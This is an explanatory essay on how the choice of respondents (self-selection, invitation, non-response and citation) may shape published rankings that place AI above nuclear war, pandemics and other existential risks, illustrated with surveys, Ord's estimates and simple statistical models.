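# Who gets asked: selection effects in rankings of AI and other existential risks

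## What is being ranked, and why does it matter who is asked?

An existential catastrophe is human extinction, or some other event that permanently and drastically limits what humanity could become. An existential risk is a possible cause of one. The usual candidates are nuclear war, pandemics (natural and engineered), climate change, asteroid impacts, supervolcanic eruptions and artificial intelligence. Since the early 2000s, researchers in a small field have tried to estimate how likely each is to cause such a catastrophe, and most of the published tables that compare these risks rank AI first or joint first. Most of those tables also draw on people from a few connected circles where worry about AI is common. It is therefore unclear how much AI's rank reflects the danger and how much it reflects the choice of respondents.

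### Extinction, existential catastrophe and global catastrophe

Forecasters need a cut-off for what counts as extinction. The Forecasting Research Institute, which ran a tournament on existential risks with 169 forecasters in 2022, defined extinction as fewer than 5,000 people left alive.

Existential catastrophe is a broader category than extinction. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, who did most to establish the idea, describes existential risks as those that "threaten the entire future of humanity" (Bostrom (2013), in *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority*). A permanent world dictatorship would qualify, and so would a future in which people survive but AI systems hold all the power. Extinction is not always an existential catastrophe, because the harm lies in dying out early. Greaves points out in *Concepts of existential catastrophe* that humanity must die out eventually, if only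 when the universe runs down, and that such a late extinction would not be a catastrophe in any sense relevant to a decision.

A global catastrophe kills a stated large share of people without ending the species, but writers set very different thresholds. According to Baum's (2009) review of *Global Catastrophic Risks*, its editors, Bostrom and Milan Ćirković, put the threshold at roughly 10 million deaths or $10 trillion in damage. The 2022 tournament required the death of more than 10% of humanity within five years, or about 800 million people today. The Second World War killed several times 10 million people, but well under 10% of humanity.

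The same people can rank two risks in opposite orders depending on whether they are asked about catastrophe or extinction. The tournament's participants included superforecasters, generalists with a proven record of accurate short-range forecasts. Their median estimate (the middle one when all are sorted) of the chance of causing a global catastrophe by 2100 was 4% for nuclear weapons, nearly twice the 2.13% for AI. For extinction by the same date, their median was 0.38% for AI, about five times the 0.074% for nuclear weapons.

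Dividing these figures suggests that about one nuclear catastrophe in fifty would go on to kill nearly everyone, compared with about one AI catastrophe in six. These fractions are only rough, because dividing one median by another doesn't give an exact conditional probability. Forecasters noted that a nuclear war would mainly hit the Northern Hemisphere and would probably spare remote islands and the Arctic tundra.

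An older poll has a similar pattern. In *Global Catastrophic Risks Survey*, Sandberg and Bostrom (2008) asked participants at an Oxford conference to estimate the chance of disasters of several sizes before 2100. The median estimate for a disaster killing at least a million people was 25% for weapons made with molecular nanotechnology (machinery that builds things molecule by molecule) and 10% for superintelligent AI. The median for human extinction was 5% for both, so a ranking based only on extinction would show a tie.

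### Where the probabilities come from

Geologists can date past large impacts and eruptions and use the average interval between them to estimate the chance of one in a given year. Nobody can do this for existential catastrophe, which, as Bostrom said in an interview with the journal Global Policy, "has never happened in all of human history".

In this literature, "probability" can therefore mean either a frequency in past observations or a person's degree of belief, a distinction Beard, Rowe and Fox (2024) draw in *An Analysis and Evaluation of Methods Currently Used to Quantify the Likelihood*. They reviewed 66 sources that put numbers on existential threats. In 45% of them, including every source on AI, the number rested at least partly on subjective opinion, without direct reference to a model, data or an analytical argument.

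Nuclear risk lies somewhere between asteroids and AI. Many tournament forecasters looked for a base rate, meaning how often such an event has happened before. Most took it to be zero, since the bombings of Hiroshima and Nagasaki killed far fewer than a tenth of humanity. Others counted one or two hostile uses of nuclear weapons in 77 years. One team said this choice changed the resulting probability by "an order of magnitude, or even more".

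Formal calculations also depend on judgment. Beard and colleagues cite two estimates of the chance that laboratory work on influenza sets off a pandemic. Both multiply the chance of an infected laboratory worker by the chance that containment then fails, yet they differ by a factor of more than ten million. A critic of such an estimate can still point to the input that looks wrong. When an estimate of AI risk is only someone's degree of belief, there is much less to check, and the number depends heavily on who is asked.

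Estimates depend heavily on who is asked, even for nuclear weapons. The tournament's 88 superforecasters gave a median probability of 0.074% for extinction from nuclear weapons by 2100. Thirteen domain experts, whom the organisers had recruited for their knowledge of that risk, gave 0.55%. A separate sample of 478 members of the public gave 2%, some 27 times the superforecasters' figure.

A larger sample solves only part of this problem. If people's errors are independent, they tend to cancel as the group grows, and the median approaches the truth. A bias that everyone shares does not cancel, so a survey of a thousand people who share it will produce a stable but wrong answer. Beard and colleagues worry about shared bias in close-knit fields, and about surveys that people fill in at conferences, where they may influence one another's answers.

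Better structured procedures for getting probability judgments from people, known as elicitation, help with some errors. In the Delphi technique, for instance, experts answer in several rounds and see an anonymous summary of everyone's reasons before they revise. But the organiser still chooses the experts, and Beard and colleagues warn that a biased choice can turn the exercise into a self-fulfilling prophecy.

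### The people who supply the numbers

Four overlapping groups come up again and again in this literature.

Bostrom founded the Future of Humanity Institute, a research group at Oxford University, in 2005. By its own account, it helped originate the idea of existential risk, as well as effective altruism, longtermism and AI alignment (getting AI systems to pursue the goals people intend). It closed on 16 April 2024, some years after the university's Faculty of Philosophy froze the institute's hiring and fundraising. Ough tells its history in *Looking Back at the Future of Humanity Institute*.

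Effective altruism (EA) is a movement for doing the most good with given resources, and many of its members prioritize AI risk. Rankings of risks are useful to the movement because its members compare causes by how much good an extra dollar or hour would do.

Longtermism is the view that improving the long-term future is a key moral priority of our time. The Oxford philosopher William MacAskill explained it to a general audience in his 2022 book *What We Owe the Future*. If future people could vastly outnumber people alive today, even a small reduction in the chance of existential catastrophe is worth a great deal.

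The AI safety community consists of the researchers, policy specialists and campaigners who work to prevent severe harm from advanced AI. It is much smaller than the AI research profession, and its members should not be taken to speak for that profession. In May 2023, many leading AI scientists did sign a one-sentence statement that called reducing the risk of extinction from AI a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. But experts still disagree widely about the odds. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) contrasts the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy's 99% chance of an existential catastrophe from AI with Yann LeCun's view that the chance is effectively zero.

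The overlap is in people as well as ideas. Toby Ord worked at the Future of Humanity Institute, founded the EA organisation Giving What We Can, and wrote one of the best-known tables of existential risks.

### Four points at which selection can enter

Selection here means any process that makes the opinions in a sample differ from those in the group the sample is meant to represent. It can happen at four points in producing a published table.

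1. Who takes up the field. A poll of priests will find nearly universal belief in God, in good part because unbelievers rarely enter a seminary. This is self-selection: people enter a field, or a sample, for reasons connected with the very opinion a surveyor wants to measure. People who think AI could kill everyone have an obvious reason to go and study AI risk, and people who think the idea is silly have an obvious reason to study something else.

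2. Whom the organisers invite. A pollster who rings landlines at noon will hear mostly from the retired. The list or channel through which a surveyor finds respondents is the sampling frame. For a risk survey it might be the attendance list of a conference, the readers of a forum or the authors of papers at a machine learning meeting.

3. Who answers and finishes. A hotel sends every guest a feedback form, and the guests with a complaint fill it in. When those who answer differ in opinion from those who were invited and did not, the resulting error is non-response bias. A useful measure of it is the response ratio, which is how many times likelier worried people are to answer than unworried people. If 30% of the worried reply and 15% of the unworried do, the response ratio is 2, and a group that is half worried will look two-thirds worried. Long exercises add a further chance to drop out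 before the end.

4. Whose numbers other people later collect and quote. A newspaper receives five polls and prints the most startling one. Beard and colleagues complain that existential risk researchers go on repeating weak and even discredited estimates when sounder ones are available.

Collections of risk estimates also have a sampling frame. According to the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) in Cambridge, the literature review by Beard and colleagues was the starting point for a larger spreadsheet, Michael Aird's *database of existential risk estimates*, which Aird announced on the Effective Altruism Forum. Anyone can add to it, but readers of that forum are the most likely to do so. Because seeing other people's estimates could also influence readers, Aird linked first to a copy without estimates, so that they could write down their own beforehand.

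Fixing one of these points does not fix the others. If every participant at a conference of worried people returns the form, there is no non-response bias, but the sample still consists of worried people.

### What selection could do to a ranking

A table of risks contains three kinds of information: the probability of each risk (its level), that probability divided by another risk's (the ratio), and the risk's place in the order (its rank). If one table puts AI at 10% and nuclear war at 1%, and another puts AI at 2% and nuclear war at 1.9%, AI ranks first in both. But AI is ten times as likely as nuclear war in the first table and only slightly more likely in the second.

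Decisions about priorities depend far more on the level and the ratio than on the rank. Someone choosing between existential risk and malaria nets needs the level to judge whether the danger is large enough to justify the money. Someone dividing a fixed budget among existential risks needs the ratio. If a million dollars would cut either of two risks by 1% of its size, spending it on a risk ten times as probable brings ten times the benefit. If the ratio is 1.05, the difference in probability hardly matters, and the choice depends on which risk is easier to reduce or has fewer people working on it. A funder who knows only that AI ranks first can tell that the probabilities favor spending on AI, but not how strongly.

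The effect of selection on these quantities depends on the kind of worry it favours. People with general concern give high probabilities to catastrophes of every kind. Too much general concern in a sample will inflate all the probabilities, perhaps leaving their ratios more or less intact. People with AI-specific concern give a high probability to catastrophe from AI in particular, and too much of this concern raises the estimates for AI relative to those for other risks. Real samples may have both. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that specialists in the 2022 tournament were generally more pessimistic than the superforecasters, especially about long-run threats from AI.

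Three claims about AI's place follow, and critics and defenders of the tables often run them together. The weakest is that selection raises AI's number. A stronger one is that selection widens AI's lead, so that AI would still come first without it, but by less. The strongest is that selection creates the lead, and that some other risk would otherwise be on top. Suppose a published table gives AI 6% and nuclear war 2%. What selection has done depends on what a comparable group without the selection would have answered:

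| AI, without selection | Nuclear war, without selection | Effect of selection |
|---|---|---|
| 3% | 1% | Raises AI's number; the lead stays at three to one |
| 3% | 2% | Raises AI's number and widens the lead from 1.5 to one to three to one |
| 1% | 2% | Raises AI's number and creates the lead |

In the first two rows, the published 6% is twice the unselected figure, but AI's lead doubled in only one of them and stayed the same in the other. Evidence about the AI estimate alone is not enough to distinguish these cases. A critic who shows that worried researchers answer AI surveys more often has a good argument that the published level is too high, but would still need to find out what the missing respondents think about nuclear war to judge whether AI's lead is too large as well.

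## Who produced the tables that put AI first?

### The 2008 conference survey

The earliest of the well-known tables came from an informal survey that Sandberg and Bostrom, researchers at the Future of Humanity Institute, ran at the institute's Global Catastrophic Risk Conference in Oxford in July 2008. Superintelligent AI and nanotechnology weapons tied for first, at 5% each for extinction by 2100. All wars combined stood at 4%, an engineered pandemic at 2% and nuclear war at 1%. The median estimate for extinction from any cause was 19%.

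The five-page report does not give the number of respondents. Michael Aird, in a footnote to his post announcing his *database of existential risk estimates*, writes that the appendix to Beard and colleagues' review gives the number as 13. If that is right, each median comes from at most 13 answers, and AI could have ranked behind war or ahead of nanotechnology if a few respondents had answered differently.

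Sandberg and Bostrom left blank answers out of the medians, while warning that some might have meant zero. In an invented example, 13 people return the form and four leave the AI question blank because they think the idea absurd. The other nine write 0.1%, 0.5%, 1%, 2%, 5%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 30%, so the median is 5%. If the four blanks are counted as zeros, the median falls to 1%, the survey's figure for nuclear war. Sandberg and Bostrom did not report how many blanks each question drew. But people are probably more likely to leave a question blank out of dismissal when the risk is speculative than when it is familiar, so excluding blanks may well have raised the medians for AI and nanotechnology more than those for war.

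The medians are also hard to reconcile. The median was 5% for nanotechnology weapons but only 4% for all wars, even though a war is the most likely setting for such weapons to kill everyone. Respondents may have had terrorists in mind, or different people may have skipped the two questions. Either way, a gap of one percentage point in this survey means very little.

Few of the speakers at this conference were AI specialists, who could easily have put AI on top if they had filled the room. Only one of the 21 talks was about AI, given on the last morning by Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early advocate of AI alignment research. Three talks dealt with asteroids, comets and other cosmic threats, two with nuclear war and nuclear terrorism, two with pandemics and biosecurity, and one each with climate change and nanotechnology. The rest covered subjects such as insurance, particle physics, social collapse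 and cognitive bias. The host's summary of the topics, in the Oxford Martin School's *Global Catastrophic Risks* (2008), omits AI. The respondents' advice to policymakers is also consistent with a group not dominated by AI specialists. Several wanted nuclear disarmament, or at least smaller arsenals, but they were split on whether to withhold funds from AI and nanotechnology or launch crash programmes.

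This evidence counts against the simplest selection effect, in which AI researchers voted for their own subject, but it doesn't rule out others. Not every speaker necessarily filled in the form, and if only 13 people did, the nuclear and asteroid experts may not have been among them. Everyone there had also chosen to spend four days on catastrophe, which selects for people worried about catastrophe in general and would raise the figures in every row. AI and nanotechnology tied for first with one talk each, so the sample may have leaned towards people who took speculative technology seriously, with no special attachment to AI.

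### Ord's table

Aird complained in 2020 that the 2008 survey had become the source nearly everyone cited, and he expected Toby Ord's new estimates to take over that role. They appear in Ord's book *The Precipice* (2020). Ord ran no survey: the numbers are his own judgments, and he told readers to trust them only for the right order of magnitude. Aird (2020) copied them row by row into his spreadsheet. Here they stand beside the conference medians:

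| Risk | Sandberg and Bostrom: extinction by 2100 | Ord: existential catastrophe by 2120 |
|---|---|---|
| AI | 5% | 10% |
| Nanotechnology weapons | 5% | no separate row |
| All wars | 4% | no row |
| Engineered pandemic | 2% | 3.3% |
| Nuclear war | 1% | 0.1% |
| Climate change | no row | 0.1% |
| Natural pandemic | 0.05% | 0.01% |
| Supervolcano | no row | 0.01% |
| Asteroid or comet | no row | 0.0001% |
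| All causes | 19% | 17% |

Ord also gave 3.3% to unforeseen human-made risks and 2% to other human-made risks, a group that includes nanotechnology.

AI's estimated risk was five times that of nuclear war in the first table and a hundred times in the second. Most of that change came from the nuclear estimate, which fell tenfold even though Ord was estimating a broader outcome than extinction over a longer period. The AI estimate only doubled. The low nuclear estimate therefore deserves as much scrutiny as the high AI one from anyone who suspects that selection widened AI's lead.

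Ord explained both numbers in an interview that Aird quotes. He put the chance of a full-scale nuclear war in the next century at 5%, and the chance that such a war would end human potential at 2%, which gives 0.1%. For AI, he started from a 50% chance that people build something more intelligent than humanity this century, and a 20% chance that humanity then loses control of its future, which gives 10%. His estimate for AI is a hundred times higher because he thinks the triggering event is ten times as likely, and ten times as likely to cause an existential catastrophe if it happens.

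Ord supported the 50% with surveys of AI experts and of the public, which he said gave about the same answer. For the 20%, he cited the people trying to align AI with human values, who he said were finding the work extremely difficult and were "not that hopeful about it." Those people are a self-selected group, so selection can affect a table even when its author polls nobody. Ord also argues for the danger at length in the book, so his estimate does not depend on this group alone. But if the 20% were three times too high, the risk from AI would equal that from engineered pandemics. If it were ten times too high, the risk from AI would be well below that from engineered pandemics but still ten times that from nuclear war.

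James Fodor, a critic of the book, responded with his own estimates, which Aird also recorded. He put the risk from AI at 0.05%, 200 times lower than Ord's estimate, and the risk from engineered pandemics at 0.0002%. His AI estimate is therefore 250 times his pandemic estimate, compared with three times for Ord. The comparison is rough because Fodor's AI figure covers existential catastrophe by one route, while his pandemic figure covers only extinction. He also asked readers not to take the numbers very seriously. But he thought Ord's estimate for AI was far too high and still ranked AI above engineered pandemics.

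Ord has revisited the table once, in *The Precipice Revisited*, a talk at an effective altruism conference in February 2024. He judged that climate risk had gone down because the world was no longer on the worst emissions path and climate scientists had narrowed the likely warming from a doubling of carbon dioxide to 2.5–4°C, from 1.5–4.5°C. He judged that nuclear risk had gone up because of the war in Ukraine, the approaching end of the last arms treaty between the United States and Russia, and a collapse in funding for arms control work. For pandemics and AI, he found many changes but no clear direction.

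He gave no new numbers, explaining that he had mostly rounded the old ones to the nearest factor of ten and that none had changed that much. Rounding this coarse could hide a tripling of nuclear risk, but even then his estimate for AI would be more than thirty times higher. His reasons for worrying about AI had changed more than his estimate. The book's central scenario involved AI agents pursuing their own goals, and Ord said in 2024 that it did not directly apply to language models because they were not inherently agents. He also saw a new race between the largest technology companies as a reason for more concern, and new interest from governments as a reason for less.

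### Choosing the rows

Whoever draws up the list of risks settles part of the ranking before anyone answers. The 2008 conference included talks on climate change and asteroids, but the survey form listed neither. Respondents could write in other risks, and several named climate-induced disasters, ecological and resource crises, or a totalitarian world government. Sandberg and Bostrom reported these suggestions without probabilities, so climate change could not have ranked first, however worried the respondents were.

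Organisers also decide how finely to divide each risk. The 2008 form had separate rows for nanotechnology weapons, at 5%, and the worst nanotechnology accident, at 0.5%. A single row for nanotechnology would probably have come out slightly above AI, putting AI second. In Ord's table, AI's 10% is three times the next entry. If all his other human-made risks were combined into one row, they would total about 9%, and AI would still come first, but only narrowly.

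Splitting a risk into parts and asking about each can also change the answers, because people tend to give the parts a larger total than they would have given the whole. Sandberg and Bostrom list this "unpacking bias" among the likely flaws of their survey. It probably did not help AI's ranking there, since AI had one row while wars and pandemics had several.

### Aird's database and the 2020 forecasting thread

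Aird built his database because so many people relied on one old survey. Three articles by 80,000 Hours, an effective altruism organisation that gives career advice, cite the survey's 2008 medians, and Aird believed they had influenced his own change of career. He quoted a warning from the biosecurity researchers Piers Millett and Andrew Snyder-Beattie that the survey made no allowance for response bias and that nobody had trained the respondents beforehand to match their stated confidence to how often they are right. He hoped that putting many estimates side by side would stop readers from fixing on one.

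The May 2020 version has nine entries on existential catastrophe from AI, ranging from Fodor's 0.05% to alignment researcher Buck Shlegeris's 50%. Several come from AI safety researchers who offered a number in conversation. Paul Christiano, one of the best known, said AI reduced the expected value of the future by about 10%, and added, "I made up 10%, it's kind of a random number."

Few of these people said anything comparable about other risks. Only three sources in that version rate both AI and nuclear war: the 2008 survey, Ord's book and a 2015 report for a Swedish foundation. The database holds plenty of evidence about how high some people rate the risk from AI, but very little about whether they rate it above other risks. Some of the nuclear entries also rest on little evidence. One depends on a questionnaire about the effects of a nuclear war that the researcher David Denkenberger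 sent to 31 people who study global catastrophes. Seven people answered, including Denkenberger himself.

In September 2020 staff at Ought, a research organisation, invited readers of LessWrong, a forum where AI risk is a central topic, to post their own forecasts of existential catastrophe. By 26 September eight people had done so in *Forecasting thread existential risk*, and their forecasts averaged a 19.3% chance of catastrophe before 2120. The thread asked only for a total and for dates, though it is sometimes counted among the rankings, so AI's place shows only in how people reached their answers. Two of them multiplied their forecast for the arrival of human-level AI by a roughly one-half chance that things go badly, then either added a little for other risks or ignored them. Another started with Ord's estimate of one in six and lowered it slightly. A fourth used an earlier series on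 the forecasting site Metaculus, where users had given a 9.2% chance that some catastrophe kills more than 95% of humanity by 2100, with AI accounting for 7.3 percentage points of that.

In the thread, one forecaster suggested that high estimates might be less visible than low ones because people are shy of sounding alarmist. Aird replied that the "stronger bias would be selection effects in who even makes these estimates". Most people who think existential catastrophe very unlikely never write down a number. If they did, few readers would treat them as experts, because they would not have spent years studying a risk they thought was low. Readers who look for experts therefore partly select for people who think the risk is higher.

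The forecaster answered that he only paid attention to people who had shown they could "reason seriously about weird futures", and that he could not think of one who put the risk from AI below about 10%. Aird named several who probably did, including William MacAskill and the median respondent of 2008. Aird also objected to the test, writing that he had never shown he could reason seriously about tax policy because he thought the long-term future mattered more. A tax specialist who ignored him for not having shown this would hear only from people who already thought tax policy was important.

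Aird did not conclude that anyone should adjust their estimates massively, and he said he would keep listening to the specialists. His argument also applies to all existential risks, so on its own it would lead us to expect high numbers throughout a table. The forecaster's test favors AI more. An arms control expert can work on nuclear war for a whole career without discussing a weird future, and would then drop out of the sample, while nearly everyone who worries about superintelligence would stay in.

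### Reports from other institutions

The 2015 report *12 Risks that threaten human civilisation* came partly from within these circles, although its publisher, the Global Challenges Foundation, was mainly concerned with climate change, other environmental damage and political violence. Stuart Armstrong, one of its two authors, worked at Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute; the other, Dennis Pamlin, worked for the foundation. They chose the risks from academic literature and the priorities of leading organisations, then tested the list at two workshops, one with financial experts in London and the other with risk experts at the institute. Common Dreams (2015), an American news site, attributed the study to Oxford University researchers, but only Armstrong worked there.

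The report estimated the chance of an "infinite impact" within a century, meaning that civilisation collapses and never recovers or that everyone dies. In the figures that Aird copied, climate change has 0.01%, nuclear war 0.005% and a supervolcano 0.00003%. AI has a range of 0 to 10%, so it could rank anywhere from last to far ahead of every other risk. Pamlin and Armstrong called the numbers placeholder estimates and planned to refine them. Beard and colleagues later complained that the pair had no transparent method for reaching them. Aird's database also includes a 2014 interview in which Armstrong put the chance that humanity does not survive AI at between a third and a half.

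The Global Challenges Foundation's later reports assign each risk to a chapter. *Global Catastrophic Risks 2020* puts the chapter on AI last, after supervolcanoes. *Global Catastrophic Risk Report 2026* opens with a chapter on tipping points in the Earth system by two leaders of a scientific commission on that subject. The order of chapters is not a ranking by probability, but it shows that an organisation with environmental priorities need not put AI first.

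The American research institute RAND, which is less closely connected to Oxford, assessed AI, asteroids and comets, nuclear war, severe climate change, pandemics and supervolcanoes for the US government (RAND, 2024). Congress had set that list in a 2022 law, so AI was included because legislators thought it worth asking about. The law also defined existential risk as the potential for human extinction, as AEI's *Global existential risks* notes. That is a narrower outcome than Ord's. RAND's *Global Catastrophic Risk Assessment* offers likelihoods only "where feasible", and it treats AI largely as something that could make other dangers worse, including nuclear war, pandemics and the failure of critical infrastructure. This approach does not produce a ranking and makes one hard to construct, because a nuclear war set off by an AI error could be counted under either AI or nuclear war.

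United Nations bodies have taken a similar approach. The International Science Council's *Hazards with escalation potential* (2023), a joint report with the UN's disaster risk office, sorts hazards into geological, biological, technological and social groups, and includes entries for nuclear weapons and deadly pandemics. It lists AI later, alongside climate change, among the "missing and underrepresented drivers" of global risk.

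These institutions mostly declined to put the risks on one scale, and none of them supplies a table that ranks nuclear war or climate change above AI. The rankings come from the people willing to put a number on the risk from AI, and until 2020 those people were concentrated around one Oxford institute.

### How many of these sources are independent?

The three comparative tables in Aird's database come from the same address, and the people who produced them were also connected in other ways. Sandberg and Bostrom ran the 2008 survey at a conference where Sandberg also gave a talk with Ord and a third colleague on estimating risks with low probabilities and high stakes. Ord later advised 80,000 Hours, according to its *Toby Ord on the precipice and humanity’s potential futures*, and 80,000 Hours was one of the main channels through which the 2008 medians reached readers. Sandberg also adapted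 Denkenberger's model to produce one of the database's nuclear estimates.

The later estimates depend partly on the earlier ones, because contributors had read some of the same material. Aird warned on the front page of the spreadsheet that many contributors had probably seen each other's numbers and talked at length. One of the eight forecasts in the LessWrong thread, for example, is Ord's total, slightly reduced. A reader who raised their estimate after seeing Ord's table, and raised it again after seeing the thread, would have counted some of the same evidence twice. CSER's *Databases of existential risk estimates* fairly describes the enlarged collection as a repository for the field's "collective judgement", but the estimates in it are not independent measurements.

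Some of the groups behind these tables also shared a funder. Open Philanthropy, a foundation with close ties to effective altruism, made large grants to the Future of Humanity Institute and to 80,000 Hours. Beard and colleagues report that it also commissioned a team of superforecasters to estimate the chance of nuclear war. A funder can affect a table without influencing anybody's answer, because people who find these risks plausible can get paid to spend years estimating them and others mostly cannot.

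Some of the official reports have links to existential risk research. In 2023, the UN's disaster risk office (UNDRR) and the International Science Council published a briefing note on hazards with existential potential. A later review for UNDRR describes the note as a collaboration with CSER and the Simon Institute for Longterm Governance. It is unclear whether this shaped what the UN bodies wrote about AI.

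A standard formula gives a sense of how much such links matter. If *n* estimates are equally reliable and the errors of any two have a correlation of *r*, their average is only as reliable as *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*) independent estimates. Nobody has measured the correlation between these three tables, but if it were 0.7, for illustration, they would count as 3 / 2.4, or 1.25, independent estimates. The count could range from three with no correlation to one with perfect correlation, and the shared institute, colleagues and reading make a figure closer to one more plausible. A high correlation would mean that the tables' agreement adds little to the evidence from any one of them, though it would not show that they are wrong about AI.

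## When does a skewed sample change the order of risks?

Worried people can make up most of a sample without changing which risk ranks first. Their effect on the ranking depends on how much more often they respond than other people, and on whether they worry about AI in particular or about catastrophes of every kind.

### From the population to the sample

Suppose a surveyor invites 1,000 people to rate several risks, and 200 of those people are worried about AI. Half of the worried people reply, but only a tenth of the others do. The surveyor receives replies from 100 worried people and 80 others, so worried people make up 56% of the respondents, though they were only 20% of those invited.

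In general, let *p* be the worried share of the population and *k* the response ratio, which here is 50% / 10% = 5. Worried replies are proportional to *kp* and unworried replies to 1 − *p*. The worried share among respondents, *s*, is therefore

*s* = *kp* / (*kp* + 1 − *p*)

Solving for *p* gives the population share that lies behind a given sample:

*p* = *s* / (*s* + *k*(1 − *s*))

For instance, if 60% of respondents are worried and the response ratio is 3, a third of the population is worried. Neither formula includes the overall response rate. If 5% of the worried people and 1% of the others had replied, the sample would have been a tenth of the size, but 56% of respondents would still have been worried.

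The formula is simpler in odds, meaning a share divided by the remainder: *s*/(1 − *s*) = *k* × *p*/(1 − *p*). Selection multiplies the odds by *k*, and if there are several rounds of selection, their factors multiply together. To be in a survey of specialists, a person has to enter the field, receive an invitation and then answer it. If worried people were 1.6 times as likely as others to get through each step, they would be about 4.1 times as likely to get through all three.

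### Two populations with the same worried minority

In a hypothetical population, 20% of people assign a 10% risk to AI and 1% to nuclear war, while the other 80% assign 0.5% to AI and 1% to nuclear war. The median for AI is 0.5%, so nuclear war ranks first. In a sample, the AI median stays at 0.5% while the people more worried about AI are in the minority, and jumps to 10% once they are in the majority. They become the majority when *kp* exceeds 1 − *p*, where *p* is their share of the population and *k* is how many times as likely they are to respond as everyone else. Here, that means *k* must be above 4. If *k* were 5, selection would raise the AI median from half the nuclear war median to ten times it.

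Real answers are more spread out, so the median would rise gradually rather than jump. The threshold also depends on the size of the minority. A worried 10% of the population needs a response ratio above 9 to become the majority of respondents, while a worried 40% needs a ratio above 1.5.

The order can also depend on which average the surveyor reports. The worried fifth raise the mean for AI in this population to 2.4%, so a surveyor who reported means would put AI first even if everybody answered, though selection could still widen its lead.

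If the worried 20% instead give AI 5% and nuclear war 10%, and everyone else's estimates stay the same, a response ratio above 4 raises the AI median from 0.5% to 5% and the nuclear median from 1% to 10%. Nuclear war still ranks first, at twice the probability of AI. In both examples the published AI figure is at least ten times the population median, but selection changes the order only in the first.

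### How large response ratios get

When official records give the true share, anyone can calculate the response ratio from a survey's error. The Harvard Gazette's *Vaccination surveys fell victim to big data paradox, Harvard researchers say* (2021) reports that a very large survey run through Facebook put American vaccine uptake at 70% in spring 2021, when the actual figure was 53%. If the whole error came from who took part, vaccinated people were 2.1 times as likely to do so as unvaccinated people. *Unrepresentative Big Surveys Significantly Overestimate US Vaccine Uptake* (2021) explains that the survey's size only narrowed the confidence interval, which made the wrong figure look more certain.

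Response ratios can be higher. In Pew Research Center's *Assessing the Representativeness of Public Opinion Surveys* (2012), 55% of respondents to a telephone poll said they had done volunteer work in the past year, compared with 27% in a government survey with a much higher response rate, which implies a response ratio of 3.3. For contacting a public official, the figures were 31% and 10%, which implies a ratio of 4. Some respondents may have overstated their civic activity, so the real ratios could be lower.

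The same poll put voter registration at 75%, matching the government figure, and registered Republicans and Democrats were equally likely to respond. So the same respondents can be badly skewed on one question and accurate on another. The National Research Council's *Nonresponse in Social Science Surveys* (2013) treats non-response bias as a property of a particular estimate, not of a survey as a whole. A survey of existential risks could have a response ratio of 4 for worry about AI and 1 for worry about nuclear war, as in the first imaginary population.

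The wording of a survey invitation may affect whether people with a particular worry reply. Tourangeau, Groves and colleagues describe an earlier experiment in *The Presentation of a Web Survey, Nonresponse and Measurement Error*. Researchers posted questionnaires to contributors to the World Wildlife Fund, among others, describing some as a survey about birds and others as a survey about the design of shopping malls. Contributors who returned the bird version were much likelier to report having watched birds in the past year. A $2 payment weakened the effect, presumably because it gave people with no interest in birds a reason to reply.

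By analogy, an invitation to a survey on AI risk should attract people concerned about AI in particular, and one on global catastrophes should attract people with more general concern, but the effect is not reliable. Tourangeau and colleagues invited 3,000 members of web panels to a survey on guns or crime, naming the sponsor as a gun owners' group, a group for victims of gun violence or a neutral research centre. This made little difference to who replied. However, everyone invited had already joined a panel and completed one survey, so they may have been less selective about surveys than a busy researcher who gets an unexpected email.

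### General and AI-specific concern in log-odds

The two imaginary populations are special cases of a simple model that uses log-odds, the natural logarithm of p/(1 − p) for a probability p. Adding a constant to the log-odds multiplies a small probability by a roughly fixed factor and keeps a large one below 100%.

Let *L*(AI) and *L*(nuclear) be the log-odds that an unselected group would give to the two risks, and let *b*(AI) and *b*(nuclear) be the amounts by which selection shifts them. Then

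observed gap = [*L*(AI) − *L*(nuclear)] + [*b*(AI) − *b*(nuclear)]

The first bracket is the true gap in the unselected group's beliefs, though that group may be wrong about the danger. The second is the difference between the two shifts.

Selection raises the estimate for AI if *b*(AI) is above zero, and widens an existing AI lead over nuclear if *b*(AI) is larger than *b*(nuclear). It creates the lead only if *b*(AI) − *b*(nuclear) is larger than the observed gap, which means the true gap is negative. In the first population, selection raised the AI median by 3.1 and left the nuclear median unchanged, which turned a gap of −0.7 into one of +2.4. In the second, it raised the AI median by 2.35 and the nuclear median by 2.4, so the gap hardly changed.

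This condition gives a rough measure of how secure AI's place is in a published table. The 2008 Oxford conference survey put the risk from AI at 5% and the risk from nuclear war at 1%. Selection could have created that lead only if it inflated the odds for AI more than five times as much as the odds for nuclear war. AI's lead over all wars combined, at 4%, is much less secure, because a relative inflation of about 1.3 would account for it. Ord's estimates of 10% for AI and 0.1% for nuclear war would require a relative inflation of about 111, but he polled nobody, so the selection there would lie in which author readers chose to trust.

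If general concern adds the same amount to the log-odds of every risk, it doesn't change the gap in log-odds between AI and any other risk, so it can't change the order of the risks. AI-specific concern changes that gap by its full amount. General concern can still change the ratios between risks when probabilities are high. For example, multiplying the odds of two risks by ten raises their probabilities from 20% and 2% to 71% and 17%, which reduces the ratio from ten to one to about four to one.

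General concern probably doesn't raise every risk estimate equally, though. The record of past impacts limits how high a worried person can reasonably put the chance of an asteroid strike, and AI has no such record. A sample of people who worry about everything could therefore inflate the estimate for AI more than the one for asteroids, even if nobody in it is especially worried about AI. The comparison with nuclear war is less clear, because forecasters disagree about nuclear war's record.

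When people's views on AI affect whether they respond to a survey, selection also acts on both their general concern about risks and their specific concern about AI. Suppose that people's log-odds for AI and nuclear war follow a joint normal distribution, and that the chance of responding rises exponentially with a person's log-odds for AI. Then selection shifts the average log-odds for nuclear war by *r* × (*σ*(nuclear) / *σ*(AI)) times the shift for AI, where *r* is the correlation between people's log-odds for the two risks and each *σ* is the standard deviation of the log-odds for that risk.

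If the spreads are equal and selection multiplies the typical odds for AI by ten, the effect on AI's lead depends on the correlation:

| Correlation between the two answers | Nuclear odds multiplied by | AI's odds relative to nuclear war multiplied by |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 10 |
| 0.5 | 3.2 | 3.2 |
| 1 | 10 | 1 |

In this model, the correlation is the same in the sample as in the population, so a surveyor can estimate it from the replies. The National Research Council notes that real surveys can also have biased averages and unbiased associations, although few researchers have studied this. A survey can therefore provide some evidence of how far selection would have widened the gap, even if nobody knows the response ratio, but only if it asks the same people about both risks.

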